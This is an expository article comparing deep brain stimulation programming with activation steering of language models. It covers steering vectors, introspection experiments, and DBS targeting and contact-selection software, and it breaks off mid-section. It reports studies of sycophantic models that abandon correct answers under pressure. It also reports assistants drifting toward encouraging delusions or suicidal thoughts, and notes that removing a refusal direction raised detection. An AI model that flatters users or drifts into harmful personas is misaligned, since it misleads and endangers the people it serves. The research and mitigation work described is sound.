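# Choosing where to steer a neural network: lessons from programming deep brain stimulators

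## How brain stimulators are programmed and how networks are steered

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), a surgeon implants electrodes in the brain, and a battery-powered device sends electrical pulses through them. Doctors use it mostly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, and sometimes for epilepsy or obsessive-compulsive disorder. In activation steering, an engineer changes how a language model behaves by altering the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its trained weights. The two fields developed separately, but people in both have to decide where to intervene, how strongly, which side effects to accept, and how to tell when the intervention has stopped working. Clinicians have worked on these decisions for more than thirty years and engineers for only a few, so it makes sense to ask what engineers could borrow from them.

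### The stimulator and its settings

Alim Louis Benabid implanted the first modern DBS lead in Grenoble in 1987, to treat tremor by stimulating the thalamus, according to the review *Deep Brain Stimulation*. In 1993 his team published the case of a patient with severe parkinsonism whom they had treated by stimulating the subthalamic nucleus instead. That nucleus is now the most common DBS target in Parkinson's disease.

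The lead is a thin cylinder, about 1.3 mm across, with metal contacts near its tip. An extension cable runs under the skin of the scalp and neck from the lead to a pulse generator in the chest, which holds the battery and electronics. Amon and Alesch (2017), in *Systems for deep brain stimulation*, compared the devices then on the European market. The leads had four or eight contacts, usually 1.5 mm long, with gaps of 0.5 or 1.5 mm. A four-contact lead with the narrow gaps therefore covers 7.5 mm of tissue. Some newer leads divide the middle contacts into three segments each, so the clinician can send current out of one side of the lead.

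Current flows between two poles. In the simplest arrangement, called monopolar, a contact on the lead is the negative pole and the generator's case is the positive one. The current spreads around the contact in a rough doughnut shape and weakens with distance, as *Deep brain stimulation for the treatment of substance use disorders* illustrates. In a bipolar arrangement, both poles are on the lead, and the field is an oval between them.

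Besides the contact, the clinician chooses three settings. Amplitude is the strength of each pulse, in milliamperes or volts. Pulse width is how long each pulse lasts, in microseconds, and frequency is the number of pulses per second. For the subthalamic nucleus the usual starting point is 60 microseconds and 130 pulses per second. Schedlich-Teufer, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulation settings in subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation for parkinson's disease*, multiply the three settings to get the charge delivered per second. At an amplitude of 2 milliamperes this gives

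$$2\ \text{mA} \times 60\ \mu\text{s} \times 130\ \text{Hz} = 15.6\ \mu\text{C per second},$$

although the pulses themselves take up less than one per cent of the time.

The product is only a rough measure of dose, because the three settings are not interchangeable. The review *Deep Brain Stimulation Programming for Movement Disorders* (2019) reports that changes in amplitude improved the motor signs of Parkinson's disease more than changes of equal energy in pulse width or frequency. Frequencies below 50 Hz did not improve motor signs even when the total energy was similar, and frequencies of 5 to 10 Hz made movement worse than it was without stimulation.

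Older generators set the amplitude as a fixed voltage, but the therapeutic effect depends on the current, which by Ohm's law is the voltage divided by the resistance. The resistance of the tissue and of the electrode's surface varies over time, so a patient on a constant voltage can receive a changing dose. This is one reason manufacturers moved to generators that fix the current.

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine-producing neurons in the midbrain, and abnormal rhythms appear in the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures that help to control movement. One of these structures, the subthalamic nucleus, is small and egg-shaped. It has a motor part, an associative part (involved in thinking), a limbic part (involved in emotion) and an area for eye movements. Clinicians aim to stimulate the motor part. *Comparative evaluation of standardized imaging-guided contact selection for subthalamic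 deep brain stimulation*, a trial protocol, locates the most effective stimulation site toward the upper rear of the nucleus. Current that reaches the associative and limbic parts may disturb thinking or mood.

Current that spreads outside the nucleus can also cause side effects. The internal capsule, a thick bundle of fibres, runs along the outer side of the nucleus, and current that reaches it can make the facial muscles contract. The medial lemniscus, which carries sensation from the skin and joints, lies below and behind the nucleus, and current there causes tingling. Most side effects of DBS come from current reaching a particular structure, so an experienced clinician can often guess from a side effect where the current has gone.

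Surgeons place leads with an average precision of one or two millimetres, and the brain can shift by two to four millimetres during the operation. Once the lead is in, the clinician can adjust the device without more surgery only by programming it, which means choosing the contacts and pulse settings. Advanced devices allow thousands of combinations (Rassoulou, Sharma and colleagues, 2025, *Electrophysiological signatures predict the therapeutic window of deep brain stimulation electrode contacts*). The main aim is to find the contact with the widest therapeutic window, the range between the lowest dose that helps and the lowest dose that causes unacceptable side effects.

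Clinicians usually change a stimulator's settings after finding the first ones that work well. Schedlich-Teufer and colleagues looked back at 145 patients in Cologne. Three months after surgery, 59.3% had basic settings, meaning one contact level stimulated in all directions at 60 microseconds and 130 Hz. After a year, only 26.2% did. For the rest, clinicians had divided the current between contacts, aimed it to one side, or changed the pulse width or frequency.

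### Layers, the residual stream and the steering vector

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The numbers at any point in the stack are the model's activations.

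Each layer has two components. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither component overwrites what it receives. Each adds its output to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Leaving out a normalisation step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer ℓ as

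$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(m_\ell),$$

where $m_\ell$ is the stream just after attention has added its part. If one follows the equation back to the first layer, the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus everything that the components have added since.

Steering adds one more term. At a chosen layer and a chosen token, the engineer replaces the activation h with

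$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Here v is the steering vector, a direction in the space of activations, and α is the coefficient, which sets how far to push in that direction. The added term stays in the running total for the remaining layers and changes the input of every later attention and MLP component, so their outputs change too. Adding the term is simple arithmetic, but the changes in later outputs are hard to predict, so an engineer has to run the steered model to find out what it does.

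The method assumes that a concept, such as politeness or refusal, corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the activation's projection onto this direction measures how strongly the concept is present. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues judge it a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list representations that do not fit it.

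The commonest recipe for v is a mean difference. The engineer collects examples that show the behaviour and examples that lack it, reads the activations for both, and subtracts one average from the other. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the aim is to make answers more polite, and there are two pairs of prompts, each with a polite and a rude version of the same request. In the first pair the polite version gives the activation (3, 1) and the rude version (1, 2). In the second pair they give (4, 3) and (2, 0). Then

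$$\text{polite mean} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[(3,1)+(4,3)] = (3.5,\ 2)$$

$$\text{rude mean} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[(1,2)+(2,0)] = (1.5,\ 1)$$

$$v = (3.5,\ 2) - (1.5,\ 1) = (2,\ 1).$$

If a new prompt's activation is (1, 1), α = 1 changes it to (3, 2) and α = 2 changes it to (5, 3). A negative coefficient moves it in the opposite direction, so α = −1 gives (−1, 0).

The example also shows a weakness of small samples. The differences within the two pairs are (2, −1) and (2, 3). The first coordinate is the same in both, but the second differs even in sign, so the 1 in v may reflect these four prompts more than politeness. Larger samples help. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses 50 positive and 50 negative examples for each vector. It also describes an alternative, which is to train a linear classifier to separate the two sets and use its weights as v.

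Early work used much less data. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) built each vector from a single pair of short prompts. One vector, built from "Love" and "Hate", was applied at layer 6 with a coefficient of +5. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with "you are a liar", and the steered model with "you are the best person in my life".

A coefficient of 5 means little unless we know the length of v and the size of the residual stream. Many researchers first scale v to length one. The vector (2, 1) has length √5, about 2.24, so α = 1 with the raw vector gives the same push as α = 2.24 with the scaled one. The residual stream also varies in size from layer to layer, so the same push is a larger fraction of the stream at some layers than at others. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), which steers a model at each of its 28 layers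 in turn, corrects for this by scaling α to the average size of the stream at each layer. At layer 26 of that model, α = 300 amounts to 0.93 of the size of the stream. Brain stimulators have a similar problem when the voltage is fixed, because the current can still change. The remedy in both cases is to fix the quantity that matters, which is the current in a stimulator and the size of the push relative to the stream in a network.

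Researchers choose which tokens to steer as well as which layer. Some add the vector at every token, and others add it only while the model writes its answer. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that steering the answer's tokens made the output of most of their models unintelligible, so they steered only the end of the prompt. But with Google's Gemma-3-27B, steering the prompt alone had no effect on neutral requests, so they had to steer the answer too.

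### What corresponds to what

The table compares the main parts of the two practices. Deployment monitoring means checking a steered model's behaviour once people are using it.

| Deep brain stimulation | Activation steering | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Contact, where current enters the tissue | Layer, where the vector enters the residual stream | A lead offers a few contacts along one track; an engineer can try every layer |
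| Amplitude | Coefficient α | Amplitude has physical units; the meaning of α depends on the length of v and the size of the stream |
| Current spread into neighbouring tissue | Interference between features with overlapping directions | Neighbouring tissue has a known place and often a known function; overlapping features mostly have neither |
| Patient follow-up | Deployment monitoring | A patient's brain and illness change; a network's weights stay fixed while its users, prompts and software change |

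Pulse width and frequency are missing because steering has no good counterpart for them. The closest is the choice of which tokens to steer, which determines how often the model is steered.

The third row needs more explanation. A feature is whatever in a network's activations represents a concept, which in the simplest case is a direction. Many researchers think networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which they call superposition. A space can hold only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so under superposition the directions of some features must overlap. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the result as interference, meaning that a reading along one feature's direction also picks up features that overlap with it.

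The same geometry applies when an engineer writes to the stream. Suppose that, in the example above, the direction u = (0, 1) stands for formal vocabulary. The reading along u is the dot product of u with the activation, and steering changes it to

$$u \cdot (h + \alpha v) = u \cdot h + \alpha\,(u \cdot v).$$

For the activation (1, 1), the reading for formal words starts at 1. It rises to 2 when α = 1 and to 3 when α = 2, although the steering was not meant to make the words more formal. This unwanted change grows with α and with the overlap between the feature and v. A feature along (1, −2) is perpendicular to v, so its reading stays at −1 for any α. This holds only at the steered layer, since later layers can spread the effect further. Superposition is still a hypothesis about large models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and some off-target effects of steering may have other causes.

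Engineers might copy a practice from each row of the table. For instance, clinicians usually hold pulse width and frequency constant while they raise the amplitude on one contact, so it may be reasonable for engineers to hold the vector and the layer constant while they raise α. Each of these practices is a hypothesis that needs evidence from networks before anyone relies on it, because success with patients is no evidence that a practice works in networks. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a DBS protocol improves steering.

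### Where the comparison breaks down

Some of the differences favour the engineer, and the interpretability researcher Chris Olah listed several in the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Engineers can record every neuron in an artificial network without noise, on any number of inputs. The neurons do not fatigue or change between recordings. Researchers in different places can study exactly the same network, while a neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron soon loses access to it.

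An engineer steering a network can copy the model, test a setting, discard the copy and start again from the same state, thousands of times if necessary. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), the model always picks its most probable next token, which removes randomness, so any difference between two outputs comes from α alone. A run with α = 0 checks that the software itself does not change the output. A clinician has to wait for the effect of one setting to fade before testing the next, and the patient gets tired. Some clinical habits probably exist only because the patient's time is short, and engineers have no reason to adopt those.

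The engineer knows the exact value of every activation but usually does not know which features the network has or which directions represent them. Shi and colleagues note that researchers have to estimate the features from activations or weights, and that a high score for the estimates can be misleading.

Steering requires a choice that DBS does not. A clinician picks a place and a pulse, and the tissue determines what the pulse does, but an engineer must pick a direction as well as a place, and the direction carries the content of the intervention. (The "directional" leads of DBS only aim current through physical space.) The choice of direction can greatly affect how often steering works. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the method of intervention the same across three models and changed only the text and tokens from which they built the steering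 vector. Steering succeeded 47.6% of the time on average when they built it from the activation at the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, and 19.8% of the time when they averaged activations over answers that displayed the behaviour. These were the best results over all the layers and strengths they tried, so searching for a better site or dose within that range would not have closed the gap.

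Every patient has a subthalamic nucleus in roughly the same place, so what a surgeon learns from one patient helps with the next. Much less carries over from one neural network to another. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) took vectors from one training run of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, and applied them to runs that differed only in their random starting point. The vectors disturbed the other networks' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original network's. The same coefficient therefore had effects of very different sizes in networks with the same design.

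Steering vectors transfer better between models with a common ancestor. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) took vectors that improve mathematical reasoning and swapped them between related models, such as a Qwen2.5 base model and the versions its developers had trained further for chat or mathematics. Most swapped vectors kept a good part of their benefit. A map made for one model may therefore help with its descendants, but an engineer who moves to an unrelated model will probably need to make a new one.

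The last difference is that a patient can tell the clinician about side effects such as tingling, double vision or a sudden change of mood. A language model can also answer questions about itself, but its answers are weak evidence. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports the most favourable results. The researchers added vectors for concepts such as "bread" to a model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. At one setting, Gemma3-27B reported the injection in 10.8% of the trials that had one and never in the trials without. A "yes" was therefore evidence of an injection, but a "no" was very little evidence that there had been none. Detection varied widely by concept, and it rose to 63.8% after the researchers removed the direction associated with refusal, though this also led to some false alarms.

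Even when a model answers "yes," it may have detected only that something is odd, not what it is. Singh and colleagues added a condition that left the activations unchanged but used the prompt to tell the model it was obsessed with some concept. Models that had done well at telling steered trials from normal ones often reported these trials as injections. Llama-3.1-70B still performed near chance when given a separate option for a manipulated prompt.

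*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that steering made a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, more likely to say "yes" to almost any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater, and that this shift fully accounted for its apparent detection of injected thoughts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives good reason to doubt that the same explanation covers larger models, because for some pairs of concepts, a vector and its exact opposite both triggered detection, which a single "yes" direction could not produce. All of these experiments tested only whether the model had noticed an intervention. An engineer looking for side effects would need to know whether the model could say what the intervention had damaged.

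## Deciding whether to intervene and what must stay unchanged

Engineers can't rely on a language model's own reports to learn what steering has damaged, so they have to decide in advance which behaviours to check. This is also a sensible time to decide whether to steer at all. DBS teams make both decisions before surgery.

### How clinicians select patients

Samanci (2026), in *Deep brain stimulation in movement disorders*, cites estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of people with Parkinson's disease could benefit significantly from DBS. To find them, a team first needs a firm diagnosis. Several other diseases, such as multiple system atrophy, resemble Parkinson's, and there is no evidence that DBS helps with them. Most become recognisable within four or five years of the first symptoms, so a team in doubt can wait. (A wrong diagnosis is also one reason why DBS fails later.)

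The team then tests how well the patient responds to levodopa, the standard drug, which the brain converts into dopamine. The patient goes without medication for 8 to 12 hours, and a clinician scores their movement on a standard scale, where a higher score is worse. The patient then takes their usual dose, and the clinician scores them again. Many centres expect an improvement of at least 30%. One published protocol recommends 33%, such as a fall from 45 points to 30.

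The test is informative because stimulating the subthalamic nucleus has much the same effects as levodopa. DBS usually improves slowness, stiffness, the swings between good and bad hours, and dyskinesias, the involuntary movements that levodopa can cause. Quiet speech, trouble swallowing, poor balance and freezing while walking often improve little, and symptoms that do not respond to medication can get worse after surgery. Tremor is an exception, since DBS can control tremor that drugs do not.

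Dementia usually rules a patient out for DBS, because DBS may speed up cognitive decline and the device is hard to adjust when a patient struggles to describe symptoms. Severe depression or a risk of suicide also counts against surgery, though a team may reconsider after successful treatment. The team and the patient also need to agree on the goal of the operation, because a patient whose main problem is falling will probably be disappointed.

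The goal also affects the choice of target. The main alternative to the subthalamic nucleus is the globus pallidus internus, another part of the basal ganglia. Stimulating either one improves movement about equally. Patients with subthalamic stimulation can cut their medication by about half on average, so it suits people who need a lower dose. Pallidal stimulation suppresses dyskinesias directly, so patients can keep taking their drugs, and it carries less risk to speech and balance. It may also cause fewer problems with mood and thinking, although some studies found no difference.

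Surgery is expensive and risky, which explains much of this caution. Steering takes little effort and is easy to undo, so an engineer could reasonably skip the prediction and try it. But a trial only reveals failures in the behaviours that somebody measures, so steering can look successful while it damages something else. An engineer therefore needs the agreed goal and the list of things to protect at least as much as a surgeon does.

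### What engineers steer for

Much of the recent safety work on steering concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user whether or not the user is right. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) gave two models a user's opinion on a philosophical question and two possible answers. Without steering, Gemma 2 27B chose the answer that matched the user's opinion 59.7% of the time, and Qwen 3 32B did so 84% of the time. A vector built from about 2,000 labelled pairs lowered Gemma's rate by 8.9 percentage points. A ready-made vector for the role of a sceptic, built without any data on sycophancy, lowered it by 9.6 points. On Qwen, random vectors of the same size also reduced sycophancy on average, so part of the improvement there may have come from disturbing the model in any direction.

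Other results are larger. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that steering reduced sycophancy in all 30 configurations tested, in one case from 76.5% to 24.3%. The reductions tended to be greater where sycophancy was more common before steering.

Engineers also steer models away from hallucination, or inventing facts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which an automated pipeline builds from a written description of a trait. Engineers can use these vectors to both monitor and suppress the trait.

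A third use is to stop a model from drifting out of its normal character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, subtracted a model's average activation while it played other characters from its average as the default assistant. They found that models drifted away from the assistant end of this direction in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, and sometimes went on to encourage delusions or suicidal thoughts. Their remedy, activation capping, acts only when the activation's projection on the direction falls below a floor τ. With v scaled to length one, it amounts to

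$$h' = h + \max(0,\ \tau - v\cdot h)\,v.$$

On two models, the best setting cut harmful responses to prompts that exploit role-play by nearly 60%, with almost no loss on four tests of ability. The researchers chose that setting using these same tests, so the figure is probably a little optimistic. None of their models was a frontier model.

### Whether a prompt would do as well

A developer who wants a less sycophantic model can also ask for one in the prompt or fine-tune the model (train its weights further). *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with these options on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two small Gemma models. Each method had to make the model bring a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.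 The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, but one with 2, 2 and 0 gets 0, so a method cannot make up for nonsense by mentioning the concept often. For each concept, the researchers chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

Prompting scored highest, with an average of 0.894. The best fine-tuning method scored 0.741, and the mean-difference vector only 0.239. Yet the same mean-difference vectors were among the best tools for detecting whether a text contained a concept. A direction that detects a concept well may therefore work poorly for steering the model toward it.

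Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, tried to close the gap by copying what prompts do. They ran a model on the same answer with and without a steering prompt and subtracted the activations. The prompt had changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes every token equally. They therefore let the strength depend on the activation itself:

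$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lambda(h)\,v, \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0,\ w\cdot h + b).$$

In the version that did best on AxBench, they applied this at every layer and trained v, w and b to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. The table's first row shows their scores and the other rows show those of Wu and colleagues, all for the part of AxBench that uses layer 20.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
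|---|---|---|
| Steering trained to imitate prompts | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning of activations) | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 0.714 | not tested |
| LoRA (fine-tuning of small added matrices) | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained steering vector) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

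A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large set of candidate features without labels. Poor feature selection may partly explain why it ranked at the bottom. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) brought its performance close to LoRA's by using supervised data to choose and label the features.

The imitation method beat prompting on both models, although it made the smaller model's answers noticeably less relevant. It did worse than prompting on a test of formatting instructions. On that test, with Gemma-2-9B, prompting alone scored 85.7% and the best steering alone scored 71.9%, but prompting combined with steering scored 93.1%.

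*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026), a broader evaluation, is less favourable to steering. It counts losses in language quality, ability, safety and reliability against the gain in the target behaviour. No activation steering method produced a larger gain than prompting without also doing more harm, on either of the two models tested. Some of these methods had beaten prompting on earlier benchmarks.

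So engineers should normally try a good prompt first, much as a DBS team first gets the medication right. Steering makes more sense when there is a specific reason to expect prompts to fail. Users can override a prompt with their own instructions, and Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models followed a system-prompt persona less and less within a few turns. AxBench does not cover either problem, and adding the Golden Gate Bridge to an answer is quite different from suppressing a harmful habit. Fine-tuning has lasting effects, but it costs more and can accidentally weaken a model's earlier safety training.

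### Behaviours and inputs that resist steering

A steering vector can improve a model's behaviour on average and still fail on many inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to examine this across a wide range of behaviours, with 40 sets of multiple-choice questions and two models. The researchers applied each vector at seven strengths, measured how strongly the model favoured the answer that showed the behaviour, and fitted a line for each question. In several sets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions, meaning that the vector did the opposite of what was intended. Some behaviours hardly responded at all. Part of the variation depended on whether the target answer was labelled A or B, even though the researchers had balanced the labels when they built the vectors.

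Rewording the training prompts does not seem to solve the problem. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compared seven types of prompt in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. All seven worked on average but often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual inputs, and none was clearly best.

What did predict success was the geometry of the training examples. Each pair of examples gives a difference between two activations, and steering worked better when these differences pointed the same way. The two politeness pairs in the earlier example had differences of (2, −1) and (2, 3). The cosine of the angle between them is

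$$\frac{2\cdot 2 + (-1)\cdot 3}{\sqrt{5}\,\sqrt{13}} \approx 0.12,$$

where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle, so politeness would look like a poor candidate. In a thesis covering 36 behaviours, Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, also found that steering was more reliable when the vector separated the positive and negative examples well. Braun's explanation is that some behaviours do not correspond to a single direction, so no single vector can control them.

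On some inputs, the model's answer has no room to improve. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, excluded questions on which the unsteered model already gave the desired answer at least 99% probability. With Aya-Expanse-8B, this left only 8 to 32 of the 100 test questions for each trait. On these questions, steering a fixed set of three layers gave worse results than no steering for three of the six traits.

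The closest equivalent to a levodopa test is in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026). The researchers asked two small models trivia questions and then objected to the answers, for example by asking "Are you sure?" The models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases. Before steering against this, the researchers checked whether a mean-difference direction could predict which answers the model would abandon. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. They set a pass mark of 0.70 in advance.

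In a pilot, the direction scored 0.81 on the examples used to build it, but only 0.53 on held-out questions. With more data, the held-out scores were 0.58 and 0.55, and the researchers did not intervene. The same procedure detected whether the user had objected with a perfect 1.0, so the method was working.

### A written indication for reducing sycophancy

In medicine, an indication is a reason to use a treatment. An engineer could write one before building a steering vector. To write one for sycophancy, the engineer would first have to define it narrowly. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) separated agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims and flattery. They could steer each with little effect on the others, so a model steered to agree less with false claims may flatter just as much.

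If the behavior to change is defined too loosely, steering can also damage behavior that should stay the same. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) built a steering vector from the difference between agreeing and disagreeing, and tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on both sides of each topic. Steering cut sycophantic agreement by 89%. It also cut agreement with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%, a drop that a test using only false statements would have missed.

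*BASIL* (2025) points out that changing an answer can be rational rather than sycophantic when the user supplies real evidence. The table below gives a possible indication that takes account of these results. Its limits are illustrative, and a developer would set them according to how serious errors would be in the product.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Target measure | Share of correct answers that the model changes to wrong ones after an objection without evidence |
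| Required change | From 42% to 20% or less |
| Agreement with true statements | May fall by at most 2 points |
| Correction of wrong answers when the user gives evidence | May fall by at most 2 points |
| Refusal of harmful requests | May fall by at most 1 point |
| Knowledge, mathematics and instruction following | Each may fall by at most 1 point |
| Do not steer if | A prompt meets all the limits above, or the direction's held-out AUROC is below 0.70, or more than 10% of pilot questions move the wrong way |

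The indication should also specify how replies will be graded. When Aamir and Bin Adil graded replies by searching for the correct answer, their estimates of how often the models gave in were 18 and 24 points too low, because a model often mentions the right answer while abandoning it. They used a second language model to judge the final answer instead.

The list of preserved behaviours needs to be broad, because engineers cannot easily guess what steering will affect. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured steering's effects on 67 behaviours in three models and found widespread side effects. The similarity between two behaviours' vectors explained at most 23% of these side effects.

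Showing that errors stay within a small tolerance also requires a large test. Kelkar and colleagues checked their sceptic vector on 16 true and false claims, and Qwen answered all 16 correctly. But even if the true error rate were 17%, the chance of no errors in 16 independent trials would be about 5%, since $(1-0.17)^{16} \approx 0.05$. Ruling out an error rate above 2% with the same confidence would take about 150 claims without an error.

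This indication would rule out steering either of Aamir and Bin Adil's models with the direction they found, since both fell well short of 0.70. But the 0.70 threshold has less evidence behind it than the levodopa threshold. Clinicians know that patients who respond well to levodopa tend to do well with DBS, whereas Aamir and Bin Adil never steered their models, so they could not show that a direction below 0.70 fails. Engineers could test the threshold by steering some behaviours that fall below it and recording how many respond.

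## How well brain maps predict the best place to stimulate

Once a DBS team has agreed on a goal, it still has to decide where to stimulate. Before surgery, the team marks a target on a scan of the patient's brain. After surgery, software can suggest electrode contacts to the clinician based on brain scans or recordings of brain activity. Researchers have compared some of these suggestions with results in patients, and their findings give some idea of how far an engineer should trust a map when choosing which layer of a neural network to steer.

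### Why leads miss the best site

A lead can end up a few millimetres off target because it was placed imprecisely or because the brain shifted during surgery. *Deep Brain Stimulation Programming for Movement Disorders* cites studies that found such errors in up to 40% of operations. The brain shifts partly because air enters the skull when the surgeon opens it, which lets the brain sag. According to the review *Awake versus Asleep Deep Brain Stimulation Surgery*, scans taken during surgery show that the size and direction of the shift are often unpredictable, so the team can't simply allow for it in the plan.

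Even a lead that follows the plan may miss the best site, because the plan is a compromise between reaching that site and finding a straight path that avoids blood vessels and the brain's fluid-filled ventricles. Pearce, Bulluss and colleagues (2021), in *How accurately are subthalamic nucleus electrodes implanted*, therefore measured the distance from each lead to the ideal site instead of the planned one. On scans from 113 patients, a neurosurgeon marked an ideal point in the upper part of each subthalamic nucleus without seeing the leads. Half of the 226 leads passed within 1.62 mm of that point, but 12.4% missed it by more than 3 mm. One experienced team had implanted all of them, and its accuracy did not improve with practice.

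These figures cover only sideways error. If a lead is too deep or too shallow, the clinician can use a higher or lower contact. If it is too far to one side, the clinical team can aim the current with a directional lead, change the amplitude, or operate again. The Melbourne team reimplanted eight of the leads, which had a median error of 2.92 mm before the second operation.

Surgical robots can make lead placement somewhat more accurate. *Efficacy and safety of robot-assisted vs. stereotactic framework deep brain stimulation* reports an average error of 1.43 mm with a robot and 1.91 mm with the usual metal frame, and the robot group's movement also improved more. *Robotic arm vs. stereotactic frame in deep brain stimulation surgery* reports an error of about 1 mm with a robot, but no clear clinical advantage. Both studies reviewed past cases, so the groups may have differed in other ways.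 At one British centre, Hart, Posa and colleagues (2022), in *Increased variance in second electrode accuracy during deep brain stimulation*, found only 4% of leads more than 2 mm from the target. Because they measured from the intended target, this figure excludes any compromises the surgeon made when planning the path.

### From a scan to a suggested contact

Image-guided programming begins by locating the lead. Software aligns a CT scan from after surgery, which clearly shows the metal contacts, with an MRI scan from before surgery, which shows the nuclei. Many programs then stretch the images of the patient's brain to fit a standard template, so researchers can compare patients in one set of coordinates.

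The software next calculates the electric field. The field is proportional to the current, and the fields of several contacts add up. If $E_i(x)$ is the field at point x when contact i delivers 1 mA, and $a_i$ is the current through that contact in milliamperes, the total field is

$$E(x) = \sum_i a_i\,E_i(x).$$

The software therefore does the hard calculation once for each contact, and can then work out any combination by simple addition.

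After that, it estimates which tissue responds. A common method draws a boundary where the field falls to 0.2 volts per millimetre and treats everything inside as activated. Researchers call this region the volume of tissue activated. For a very small contact in uniform tissue, the field at distance r is

$$|E| = \frac{I}{4\pi\sigma r^2},$$

where I is the current and σ is the tissue's conductivity. With a current of 2 mA and a conductivity of 0.2 siemens per metre, the boundary is 2.0 mm from the contact. The distance grows with the square root of the current, so 4 mA moves the boundary out to 2.8 mm.

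Finally, the software compares the activated volume with a "sweet spot", the region where stimulation worked best in earlier patients. To find it, researchers collect many settings with known results and give each small cube of brain the average result of the settings that reached it. Suppose the settings that reached one cube improved movement by 60, 50 and 40%, and those that reached another improved it by 40, 20 and 15%. The averages are 50% and 25%, so the sweet spot is more likely to include the first cube. For a new patient, the software looks for the contact whose activated volume covers the sweet spot best.

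Errors can enter at every step. *Deep Brain Stimulation Electrode Reconstruction* reports that two programs gave significantly different coordinates for the same leads. The template adds its own errors. In *A Retrospective Comparison of Multiple Approaches to Anatomically Informed Contact Selection*, Brandt, Stopic and colleagues (2024) chose contacts so that the activated volume stopped at the top of each patient's own subthalamic nucleus. When they transferred the volumes to the template, about 30% of the region that most of the volumes shared lay outside the template's nucleus.

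The field calculation also depends on tissue conductivities that nobody measures in the individual patient. In *Patient‐Reported Feedback Suggests an Alternative Sweet Spot for Deep Brain Stimulation Programming*, Peschke, Dong and colleagues (2026) used 0.33 siemens per metre for grey matter and 0.14 for white matter. At 2 mA, the formula above puts the boundary at 1.6 mm in grey matter and 2.4 mm in white matter. The difference is half as large as a typical targeting error, and the larger sphere has more than three times the volume.

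The sharp boundary is a simplification, because whether a nerve fibre fires depends on its thickness and its angle to the field, which clinicians do not know. Roediger, Dembek and colleagues (2021) add in *StimFit* that DBS may also work in ways other than making fibres fire, such as depleting the chemicals neurons use to signal.

These models seem to be worse at predicting how strongly to stimulate than where. Brandt and colleagues cite one study in which the models poorly predicted the amplitudes that helped patients, and another in which clinicians often had to change the suggested amplitude. In *Programming of subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation*, Segura‐Amil, Nowacki and colleagues modelled particular nerve pathways instead of a volume, an approach researchers have also tried in depression. They predicted benefit from one pathway and side effects from another with good accuracy,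 but they too want prospective studies, in which clinicians use the suggested settings on new patients.

### How StimFit chooses a setting

Roediger and colleagues designed the program StimFit to rely on fewer biological assumptions. It still calculates the electric field, but instead of using an activation boundary, it uses past results to estimate how the field's strength and direction at each point relate to benefit and side effects.

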